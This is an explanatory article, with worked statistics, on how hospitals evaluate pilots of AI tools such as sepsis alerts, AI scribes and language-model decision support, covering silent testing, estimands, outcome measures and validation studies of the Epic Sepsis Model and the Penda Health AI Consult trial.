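# Evaluating pilots of AI tools in hospitals: outcome measures, workflow and clinical effects, and why pilot results fail to carry over

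## What a hospital pilot of an AI tool has to establish

In a hospital pilot of an artificial-intelligence (AI) tool, a limited group of staff or sites uses the tool in live work for a limited time so that the hospital can decide whether to expand it. The hospital can then give the tool to more wards, change something and try again, or stop using it. To choose sensibly, it has to find out whether the tool changed how staff work and whether patients fared better. It also needs some reason to expect the same results among staff who did not volunteer for the pilot. Many pilots do not establish these things. Advisory Board (2025) reported that 70% of 182 hospital leaders surveyed in late 2025 by Black Book Research, a market-research firm, had seen at least one AI pilot fail because of weak endpoints, poor fit with the workflow or gaps in the data.

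Four kinds of AI tool are now common in hospitals. A risk alert uses the patient's electronic record to estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and notifies staff when the score passes a threshold. An image reader marks suspicious findings on a scan or an endoscopy video, or moves an urgent scan up the radiologist's list. An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Language-model decision support gives clinicians written suggestions about diagnosis or treatment, or summarizes the chart.

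### From stored records to rollout

A careful hospital takes a tool through four stages: retrospective testing, silent running, a live pilot and rollout.

In retrospective testing, analysts run the model on stored records of patients whose outcomes they already know. This is cheap, puts nobody at risk, and yields most of the accuracy figures that vendors quote. Suppose the records cover 1,000 patients, of whom 50 developed sepsis, and the model flags 140 patients, including 40 of the 50. Its **sensitivity**, the share of true cases it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its **specificity**, the share of patients without sepsis it does not flag, is 850 out of 950, or 89%. Its **positive predictive value**, the share of flags that are right, is 40 out of 140, or 29%. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about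 7%, which is why an alert that works in intensive care can raise too many false alarms on a general ward, where sepsis is rarer.

When the hospital moves the alert threshold, all three figures change, but the **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) stays the same. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

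Testing a model on its developer's own data usually overstates its performance. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert that hundreds of US hospitals had deployed. When researchers tested it on patients at a large academic centre, its AUROC was 0.63. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet generated alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

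For language models, the evidence at this stage is often even weaker. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises a Stanford-Harvard report that cites a review of more than 500 studies. Nearly half of those studies used exam-style questions, and only 5% used real patient data. In a separate experiment, researchers rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the right answer became "none of the other answers". The questions still required the same medical reasoning, but some models' accuracy fell by more than a third.

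The next step is silent running, in which the tool produces outputs on current patients and the hospital records them, but no clinician sees them. The hospital learns whether the live data feed works, how many alerts a shift would bring and whether the tool is still accurate on today's patients. Accuracy may hold up well. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) lists a risk model for 12 hospitals with an AUROC of 0.87 on records from a later period and 0.85 in real time. The hospital cannot learn how staff would respond to the tool, because they don't see its outputs.

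That has to wait for the live pilot, where the hospital first sees behaviour and patients change, or fail to. The difficulty is now one of comparison. Say that 10 of 100 patients die on the wards with the tool and 20 of 100 on the wards without it. The odds of death are 10 to 90 and 20 to 80, or 0.11 and 0.25, and dividing one by the other gives an **odds ratio** of 0.44. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. (The ratio of the plain risks is 0.5. Odds ratios look more dramatic than risk ratios when the outcome is common.)

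A 95% **confidence interval** is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For these 200 patients it runs from 0.20 to 1.01. Although deaths halved, the interval just includes 1, the value for a tool with no effect. Even this interval is too narrow if the patients came from only four wards, because patients on the same ward share nurses, doctors and routines. A group of patients that researchers randomise or analyse together, such as a ward, is a **cluster**. The more similar the outcomes within a cluster, the less information each extra patient adds.

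A hospital has to roll the tool out to everyone before it can see whether an effect lasts and whether it also occurs among staff and patients unlike those in the pilot. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that a system can stay accurate on average while it gets worse in one hospital or patient group. But once every ward has the tool, the hospital has no ward without it for comparison, so it can learn little about whether the tool caused a change unless it introduced the tool in different wards at different times.

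Many tools have no published evidence beyond the early stages. Saleem and colleagues compared the evaluations in 20 emergency-department studies. Eight included live or prospective evaluation, and seven relied on retrospective testing alone.

### The chain from output to patient

A tool that helps patients by way of staff does so through a sequence of events:

1. The tool produces a correct output.
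2. Someone who can act on it sees it in time.
3. That person believes it.
4. That person acts on it.
5. The patient's care changes as a result.
6. The patient's health changes as a result.

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, similarly require evaluators to connect a model's output to a defined user, a decision, an action and a measurable outcome.

Losses at each step between a model's prediction and a patient's outcome multiply. As an invented example, suppose 100 patients are developing sepsis and a model with 80% sensitivity flags 80 of them. Staff see 60 of those alerts in time and act on 30, but in 20 of those 30 cases the team had already started antibiotics. The alert has changed care for ten patients, and antibiotics an hour sooner will alter the course of the illness in only some of them. A hospital that knows only the model's sensitivity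 therefore knows very little about how many patients' care the alert will change.

A **workflow effect** is a change in how work is done, such as its time, order, volume or burden, or in who does it. It arises as staff read the tool's outputs, weigh them and respond, and it can be large even when the patient is unaffected. A **clinical effect** is a change in patients' health, such as survival, complications or disability. It comes last, after the care itself, which hospitals track with process measures such as time to antibiotics. Hospitals use an AI scribe mainly for its workflow effect, but they accept the extra work of a sepsis alert in the hope of a clinical effect.

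In trials, AI tools have failed at different steps on the way to improving care. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviews 54 randomised trials, including a Danish trial on emergency calls (Blomberg and colleagues, 2021). The model in that trial recognised 85% of cardiac arrests. Dispatchers who received its alerts recognised 93.7%, compared with 90.5% for those who did not, a difference that chance could explain. Dispatchers often disregarded the alerts, so the tool failed mainly at the step of getting staff to believe it, though they also had little room to improve.

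Wright and colleagues (2023) tested a system that looked for diagnoses missing from patients' records across 288,832 clinical interactions. The arm using the system identified 4.6 times as many missing diagnoses as the comparison arm. Clinicians accepted 22.1% of its alerts, but later measures of care quality did not significantly improve. In a trial by Seol and colleagues (2021), an asthma tool cut the time physicians spent reviewing a chart from 11.3 minutes to 3.5, but asthma attacks did not change significantly. That trial had only 184 patients, so it could easily have missed a modest clinical benefit.

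Some trials have measured effects on care or on patients' health. Manz and colleagues (2023) used a model to select patients whose clinicians would be prompted to discuss serious illness with them, and documented conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. This is a change in care, but a documented conversation is not a health outcome. Dean and colleagues (2022) did measure a health outcome when they tested decision support for pneumonia in emergency departments. Among 6,848 patients, the odds ratio for death within 30 days was 0.62. Ceccarelli and colleagues describe this as a 38% reduction in mortality, but it is a reduction in the odds of death. They also rate the trial at high risk of bias.

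Trusting an AI tool can also cause harm. Abdelqader and colleagues cite mammography experiments in which wrong AI suggestions swayed radiologists at every level of experience, especially the inexperienced. A high acceptance rate is therefore a good sign only if most of the outputs that staff accept are correct.

### The model together with its workflow

A pilot evaluates the model together with its threshold, who receives the alert, when it arrives and the response that staff have agreed on. For example, two wards might use the same sepsis model with the same AUROC, but on one the alert goes to a nurse who has authority to take blood cultures and call a doctor, while on the other it appears as a coloured banner on a screen that the doctor opens at the end of the round. Nobody would expect the same effect on patients. If a hospital changes any part of the arrangement it piloted, it has a somewhat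 different intervention, and the old result is only a guide to its effect.

The same holds for tools that advise in text. Abdelqader and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which physicians with access to a language model reasoned no better about diagnoses than physicians with conventional resources, even though the model alone outperformed both groups. A hospital that tested only the model would have predicted a large gain. In another of the trials in the 2026 review, Fritz and colleagues (2024) gave clinicians machine-learning risk scores for surgical patients. The scores did not detectably improve the clinicians' own predictions of death, which had an AUROC of 0.793 with the scores and 0.780 without them.

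Saleem and colleagues found that successful adoption in emergency departments was more consistently associated with integration into the electronic record, design that suited the workflow and clinician involvement than with the algorithm's performance. Abdelqader and colleagues argue that many more tools fail through bad implementation than through weak models. They give no count, however, and weak models do get into clinical use, as the sepsis model with an AUROC of 0.63 did. Their list of ways a sound tool can fail is still useful before a pilot starts: the tool appears too late, sits deep in the record, alerts so often that staff stop noticing, or shifts work from physicians to nurses without anyone acknowledging it.

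### How many hospitals use and test these tools

The best adoption figures come from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed answers from 2,203 US hospitals, collected between April and October 2025 and weighted to represent the country. It found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI. AI scribes were used by 73%, risk prediction for inpatients by 70%, image interpretation by 55%, and clinical decision support, with or without a language model, by 54%.

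Hospital uptake of generative AI, which includes AI scribes and language models, reached 77% in 2025. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) reported 31.5% for 2024 in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, but they counted only tools built into the electronic record. By the same measure, uptake in 2025 was 61%, nearly double the 2024 figure.

These counts may include a hospital as a user even if only one department uses the tool. In *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, Yang and Graetz (2026) used the customer lists of Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic records, and found that 62.6% of the hospitals on its system had adopted AI scribes as of June 2025. They counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had a scribe or was still installing one.

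The figures on local evaluation are a year older and cover only predictive AI, not scribes or language models. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, reported that in 2024, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, 74% had evaluated some for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored some after they went live. The shares that had done so for most or all of their models were 71%, 57% and 58%. Everson and colleagues, who used the same survey, confirm that the questions were about evaluation on the hospital's own data. They found that 46.7% of these hospitals did all three for most or all of their models, and 32.6% did none of the three on that scale.

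Other surveys report more favorable numbers. UPMC Enterprises (2026) reported that 92% of health systems test outside vendors' AI before deployment, but the sample was 25 executives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, and their methods ranged from formal test protocols to limited pilots. More important, a hospital can truthfully report that it checked accuracy and bias without having examined how the tool affects workflow or patients.

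### What the randomised trials add up to

Of the 54 trials that Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed, 40 (74.1%) favoured the AI tool on the trial's main endpoint, nine were neutral, four were mixed and one was negative. The 74.1% is not an estimate of the chance that a hospital pilot will help patients. The largest group, 22 trials, tested conversational and adaptive tools, mostly chatbots and apps that coach patients through chronic illness, and 19 of those were favourable. The reviewers also count diagnostic accuracy and adherence to treatment as "clinical", and they acknowledge that several favourable results rest on intermediate or process outcomes. Only three trials reported purely organisational results. Median follow-up was about 12 weeks, and the reviewers judged only 16 of the 54 trials to be at low risk of bias.

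In the 15 trials of prediction and decision support, the tools that showed little or no benefit typically delivered their output as an interruptive alert or as an extra risk score that clinicians had to act on. Harry and colleagues (2022), for example, found that 2.3% of patients completed HPV vaccination with the alerts and 2.2% without. Tools that were part of an established care process, such as the pneumonia support that Dean and colleagues tested, did better.

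The pattern is plausible, but the reviewers identified it after seeing the results, by comparing trials that also differed in many other ways. The groups also overlap, since the trial by Manz and colleagues counts as a success even though its prompts asked clinicians to respond too. All five trials with the clearest signs of alert fatigue took place in US academic centres. A hospital could test the idea properly by randomising wards to receive the same model's output either as a pop-up or inside the routine order form, but none of the 54 trials made that comparison.

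## Stating the question and testing the tool silently on local patients

Before a tool goes live, the hospital should write down which effect its pilot will measure. Statisticians call this effect the **estimand**. It has six parts: the intervention, the comparison, the population, the outcome, the time span and how the difference will be expressed. If the hospital leaves any part open, whoever fills it in after the data arrive will be tempted to choose the version that makes the tool look better.

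### An estimand for a risk alert

*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical alert for delirium, a sudden confusion common among older hospital patients. When the model rates a patient's risk as high, nurses start a set of preventive measures.

| Part of the estimand | In the delirium example |
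|---|---|
| Intervention | The alert together with the nurse-led prevention bundle |
| Comparison | Usual care without the alert |
| Population | Adults aged 65 or over who are free of delirium at admission |
| Outcome | New delirium during the stay |
| Time span | Admission to discharge |
| Form of the difference | Absolute difference in risk |

Each entry limits what the hospital can learn from the pilot. The intervention is the alert plus the bundle, so if delirium falls, the hospital will not know how much the model contributed. Nurses might have done as well by giving the bundle to every patient over 65. To find out, the hospital would need to compare the alert plus the bundle with the bundle alone.

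The population is every eligible patient, whether or not the model flags them. Comparing only the flagged patients on the alert wards with all patients on the usual-care wards would be biased, because flagged patients are at higher risk to begin with. Flagged patients can be compared across the two groups of wards only if the model also runs, unseen, on the usual-care wards.

Nurses who receive delirium alerts will probably look for delirium more often and find more of it, so the alert wards could record more cases even if fewer patients develop it. Both groups of wards therefore need the same schedule of assessments, ideally by staff who do not see the alerts. If the bundle shortens stays, recorded delirium on the alert wards will also fall partly because patients there are observed for fewer days.

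The difference can be expressed as a ratio or in absolute terms. Suppose 15% of patients develop delirium under usual care and 12% with the alert and bundle. The risk ratio is 0.80, and the absolute difference is three percentage points, or 30 fewer cases per 1,000 patients. A manager needs the absolute difference to weigh the benefit against the nurses' time.

Kosmidis and colleagues distinguish the estimand from the method used to estimate it. In their example, the hospital would randomise wards and fit a regression that allows for clustering by ward. The method also assumes that wards do not influence one another, an assumption that fails if nurses rotate between wards and take the bundle with them.

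### Running the tool silently

Silent running cannot estimate any of this, but it can show whether the alert would pick out the right patients, early enough and in numbers the nurses can handle. There is no standard procedure for silent trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found widely varying terms and reporting, and no formal guidance. An international group, Project CANAIRI, is now writing guidance, and its leader would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

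A good model to copy is the silent run that Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, carried out at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine acute hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024. (An encounter is one visit or stay, and most of these were emergency visits that ended without admission.)

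The work starts with the data feed. The team matched each of the model's inputs to its local equivalent in the record system and trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters from 2023. The software then scored every adult in the hospital from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A live feed has faults that stored records can hide. For example, a blood result filed under the time of the sample may have reached the record an hour later, so a retrospective test would give the model information it could not have had at the time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) excluded 82 stays from another silent run, at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, because more than two hours of scores were missing after admission (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). That is reasonable in a study of the model, but a hospital preparing a pilot should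 count such gaps against the tool, since a live alert would have been missing too.

During its silent test, Mass General Brigham stored every score where clinicians could not see it and kept the model's version and calibration unchanged. If a vendor updates the software partway through a test, the results combine the performance of two different tools.

The hospital then has to decide which patients had sepsis, without using the model's scores. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions to the same patients. Sepsis-3, the usual research definition, combines suspected infection with organ dysfunction. It gave 5,832 encounters with sepsis and an AUROC of 0.89 for the model. SEP-1, the basis of US hospital quality reporting, gave 2,366 encounters and an AUROC of 0.94. The Adult Sepsis Event, a public-health surveillance definition that also requires sustained antibiotic treatment, gave 3,881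 encounters and an AUROC of 0.85. The team checked its data queries against 35 patient records. Such checks are worthwhile because even a definition that ignores the model depends on what staff did. Sepsis-3 includes only patients for whom someone ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone missed is not counted as a case.

The next step is to measure accuracy at the working threshold, since staff will not see the AUROC. At a score of 9, which gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity for Sepsis-3, the model caught 82.4% of cases and flagged 21.2% of all encounters. Its positive predictive value was 11.4%, so staff would have had to assess about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

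**Calibration** is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. Among 100 patients whom a well-calibrated model puts at 20% risk, about 20 develop the condition. Calibration matters wherever staff read the score as a probability. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis at any threshold. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was about five percentage points, which is large when only 2.9% of encounters involve sepsis. In a decision-curve analysis, which weighs true alerts against false ones, the model had a net benefit only where false alarms do little harm.

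The hospital also needs to know how much earlier the alert detects sepsis than staff do. The median warning came 3.4 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, but a doctor may have suspected sepsis well before then. A stricter test discards every score produced after staff first acted on a suspicion. When Dutta and colleagues discarded scores after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they instead used the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often request when they fear sepsis. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. The lactate result casts some doubt on that conclusion, although the model's average precision improved in the same analysis.

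At the Mass General Brigham rates, a threshold of 9 in a hospital with 200 new encounters a day would flag about 42 patients a day, or 14 in each eight-hour shift, of whom one or two would have sepsis. This estimate counts each patient once, so repeated alerts make the real burden heavier. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one at a threshold of 25 when they counted each stay once. When they checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly prediction, they found 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

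Part of that gap comes from how the per-stay method counts false alarms. For patients who develop sepsis, it uses only the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Staff see alerts one at a time, so the per-prediction count is a better guide to their workload.

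After a first alert, many hospitals mute further alerts on that patient for some hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to chance, because early false alarms muted the alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. The figure may overstate the harm, since a nurse who answered the early alarm might still be watching the patient.

Results for subgroups can show problems that are hidden in the average. With the same threshold at Tufts, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases among patients under 34 and 67% among those over 69. The figure for the younger group is rough because it had only 54 cases. In the older group, the model also flagged about a third of the patients who did not have sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital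 with similar results could reasonably turn the alert on only in the emergency department.

The last item is a rule for not going live, which the hospital should write before anyone sees the results. For example, the hospital with 200 encounters a day might have one sepsis nurse per shift, who can assess eight patients. It might decide to go live only if some threshold catches at least 60% of cases and flags no more than eight patients a shift. The threshold of 9 fails because it flags 14. But Dutta and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 20% at 60% sensitivity, which works out at about six flagged patients a shift, so a higher threshold passes, though it misses 40% of cases. Because the hospital picked that threshold by looking at the data, it should test it on further weeks of silent running. If no threshold passes, the hospital can retrain the model locally, confine it to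 one department or drop it.

How long the silent test should run depends on the number of cases. If the model catches 60% of 30 sepsis cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is roughly 42% to 78%, which is too wide to be much use. With 100 cases and the same sensitivity, the interval is about 50% to 70%.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, reporting an AUROC of 0.63. Epic's documents had given a figure between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the threshold the hospital was using, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

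Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 66 in every 1,000. With a sensitivity of 33%, the model flagged 22 of those 66 patients and missed 44. Its specificity was 83%, so it also flagged 159 of the 934 patients without sepsis. Staff therefore received alerts on 181 patients per 1,000 admissions, 22 of whom had sepsis. Only about five of those 22 had gone without timely antibiotics, so the alert had little to add for the other 17.

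Epic replied that the analysis had left out the tuning a hospital must do before using the model, and that the threshold was low, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to flag many possible cases. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would have missed even more cases, and its AUROC would still have been 0.63.

The argument about what counts as sepsis is harder to settle. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was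 wrong, but he considered its definition imprecise and of little use to a hospital or its patients. Because the team changed both the definition and the timing, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the fall to 0.63.

Later work suggests that the timing of predictions mattered a good deal. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor was already worried. In a further Michigan study, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers kept only the predictions made before treatment began. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when it had only the data from before tests and treatment. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median lead time of zero minutes at two county emergency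 departments in Texas.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, March 2026) examined 22 studies of Epic's predictive tools, covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), with the entire interval below the range Epic reported. The tools for readmission and end-of-life care also fell short of Epic's figures, but the index of general deterioration scored 0.79, almost exactly as Epic had reported.

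The sepsis estimate draws on only three studies, two from Michigan and one from a single network of nine hospitals. Their results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to at least run such models silently before using them.

Epic answered that the studies had mostly tested its first-generation models. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* quotes a spokesperson who pointed to the current sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own patients, and to its independent validation at four health systems. The objection is correct for sepsis, since all three studies tested version 1. But in August 2025 Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using version 1, compared with 95 organisations (731 hospitals) using version 2.

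The validation Epic had in mind, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues), appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in February 2026. It covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had first trained version 2 on local data. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

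| Health system | Sepsis cases starting in the emergency department | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value at that score | Median warning before staff first acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
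| MetroHealth | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site and every threshold. It still ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. But the new version accounts for only part of the rise from 0.63. Version 1 also scored higher on these patients, between 0.65 and 0.84, probably in part because the study included everyone who came to the emergency department, many of them clearly at low risk.

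False alerts remain the main drawback. At Michigan, where 4.1% of the analyzed encounters involved sepsis, version 2 would catch 25 sepsis cases per 1,000 encounters, miss 16, and raise 163 false alerts. It finds a larger share of cases than version 1 did in 2021, with about as many false alerts, although the two studies defined sepsis differently.

The 60% also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic considers the model's scores unreliable at that point. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they are included, an alert would have come before sepsis in about 42% of cases. No tool could have given much warning for the excluded patients, but a hospital that expects alerts before sepsis in 60% of its cases would get fewer than that.

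Wong and colleagues could not test the model silently because the hospitals already relied on sepsis alerts. A live alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient qualify as a sepsis case, which makes the model look more accurate. Anyone monitoring a tool in use faces this problem. Recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring. At Mass General Brigham, where clinicians saw no scores, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC in the same range.

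### Sepsis Watch and a paediatric model

Some models stay accurate in new hospitals. Duke Health in North Carolina developed Sepsis Watch for its own hospitals. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters at the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites, a much narrower range than the Epic model's across the nine-hospital network. The test was retrospective, using records from 2020 and 2021, and covered only emergency departments, where sepsis is easiest to predict. It measured only accuracy, and staff at a new hospital may respond less well to a model even if it stays accurate.

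*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a less smooth transition to local use. Two emergency departments in a children's health system gave nurses a pop-up alert that led clinicians to call a sepsis huddle, a brief team meeting about the patient. When the researchers evaluated the model at the threshold and timing used in practice, its accuracy was lower than the vendor had reported. They say a vendor's figures may not carry over because of local workflows, documentation habits and patients.

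Sepsis was also rare in these departments, occurring in 1,114 of 331,061 visits (0.34%) after the launch. At that rate, only about 6% of alerts would be correct even for a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

Care nevertheless seemed to improve. The mean time to antibiotics fell from 112 minutes to 102, a change of borderline statistical significance, and the first bolus of fluid came about 17 minutes sooner. Deaths within 30 days went from 45 of 741 children with sepsis to 52 of 1,114, which was not a statistically significant fall. There was no comparison group over the same period, so other changes in the departments could account for some of the improvement. Still, the result is a reason not to reject a tool merely because it is less accurate than advertised. The hospital should ask whether the tool is still accurate enough for the response it has planned.

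### Why accuracy changes from one hospital to the next

Case mix is the best documented cause. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in the nine-hospital network, version 1 of the Epic model did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. Many patients with cancer or several illnesses have abnormal pulse, blood pressure and blood results whether or not they are developing sepsis, so these measurements are less useful for telling who is. Version 2 shows the same pattern, with its lowest AUROCs at the two systems that contributed only large referral centres. Case mix can also change within one hospital. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model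 Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives a change in case mix as a possible reason, but adds that even accurate alerts are disruptive when staff are overstretched.

Changing the outcome definition can change the result even when the patients and scores stay the same. At Mass General Brigham, the choice of definition changed the AUROC by 0.09. Epic's and Michigan's figures for version 1 differed by 0.13 to 0.20, so different definitions could plausibly account for a good part of that gap. Before comparing its own result with a vendor's, a hospital should therefore find out how the vendor defined a case and what starting time it used.

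Testing habits matter because the model can use only what staff measure and record. Wong and colleagues excluded sepsis cases that lacked an early blood count, and the share excluded ranged from 10% at Emory to 30% at Michigan. Health systems differ in how quickly they draw and process blood, and a slow laboratory delays the model's first reliable score. Where doctors order lactate readily, the order itself may indicate what they suspect, and a model trained on such data may do worse in a hospital where doctors order tests differently.

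Alert thresholds do not carry over between hospitals either. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for the initial evaluation of version 2. In the four-system validation, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a threshold of 25 would catch fewer than 60% at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory. Two Michigan studies of version 1 used a threshold of 6 and found nearly the same AUROC, but the positive predictive value was 12% in one and 8% in the other, where sepsis was less common. A hospital that uses another hospital's threshold may get a quite different number of alerts, and miss a different share of cases, with the same software.

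## Choosing clinical outcomes

Once a tool has passed its silent test and staff start to see its outputs, the hospital has to decide how to measure the benefit to patients. This choice can determine whether the pilot appears to succeed. A sepsis alert might get antibiotics to patients ten minutes sooner and earn better ratings from doctors who review the charts, but not reduce deaths.

### Five kinds of measure

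Patient outcomes are things patients care about for their own sake, such as survival, disability, pain or a return to hospital. Hospitals often use a surrogate instead, which is a measurement such as blood pressure or lactate level that tends to change with the patient's health. Process measures describe the care itself. Expert-rated errors are process measures, but they should be considered separately because they depend on the reviewer's judgement and on what the reviewer can see. Balancing measures capture harm or cost that an improvement elsewhere may have caused.

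| Measure | Example for a sepsis alert | Closeness to patient benefit | Frequency | Speed | How easily the tool can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient outcome | Death within 30 days | Closest | Rare | Weeks | With difficulty |
| Surrogate | Lactate level after six hours | Close only if lowering it also helps patients | Every tested patient | Hours | Moderately, if the alert changes who has the test |
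| Process measure | Antibiotics within an hour | One step from the patient | Every treated patient | Hours | Moderately, if the alert changes when the clock starts |
| Expert-rated error | Reviewer finds that doctors missed sepsis | Depends on what the reviewer can see | Common | Weeks or months | Very easily, if the tool shapes the note |
| Balancing measure | Antibiotics for patients without an infection | Close for harms, distant for costs | Varies | Days or weeks | Moderately, if the alert changes which diagnoses staff record |

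A surrogate outcome is useful only to the extent that evidence shows changing it changes health. Ceccarelli and colleagues count as positive a trial by Aguilera and colleagues (2024) in 168 adults with diabetes and depression. Adaptive messages raised daily steps by 19%, compared with 3.9% for a control app. More walking is probably good for these patients, but a step count cannot show whether their diabetes or depression improved.

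A tool can distort a measure by changing what staff look for, as a delirium alert does when it leads nurses to assess patients more often. It can also change the records used to calculate the measure. Death is hard to distort in either way, but it is rare in most patient groups, so a pilot that counts only deaths will usually have too few to compare.

Most evaluations avoid the problem by measuring something easier than patients' health. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies. Thirteen went no further than process outcomes such as time to diagnosis, four documented clinical actions, and none measured patients' health, although one enrolled 30,405 people. Five of the 11 studies in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reported any patient outcome. According to *Viewpoint* in Becker's Hospital Review, Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg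 partly blame research funding, which may reward novelty and performance figures over evidence of clinical impact.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

Researchers have evaluated Penda Health's AI Consult tool both by rating notes and by following up patients. Penda runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. These are outpatient clinics, not hospital wards, and clinical officers, who train for three years, provide most of the care. Fevers and infections are the most common complaints.

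AI Consult works inside the electronic record. Each time an officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis, and moves to the next, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The officer then sees a green tick, a yellow bell that opens to show advice, or a red pop-up that she has to acknowledge before going on.

In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared officers with and without it across 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which visits had involved AI, rated the records of 5,666 of them. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits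 and one fewer treatment error per 14. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

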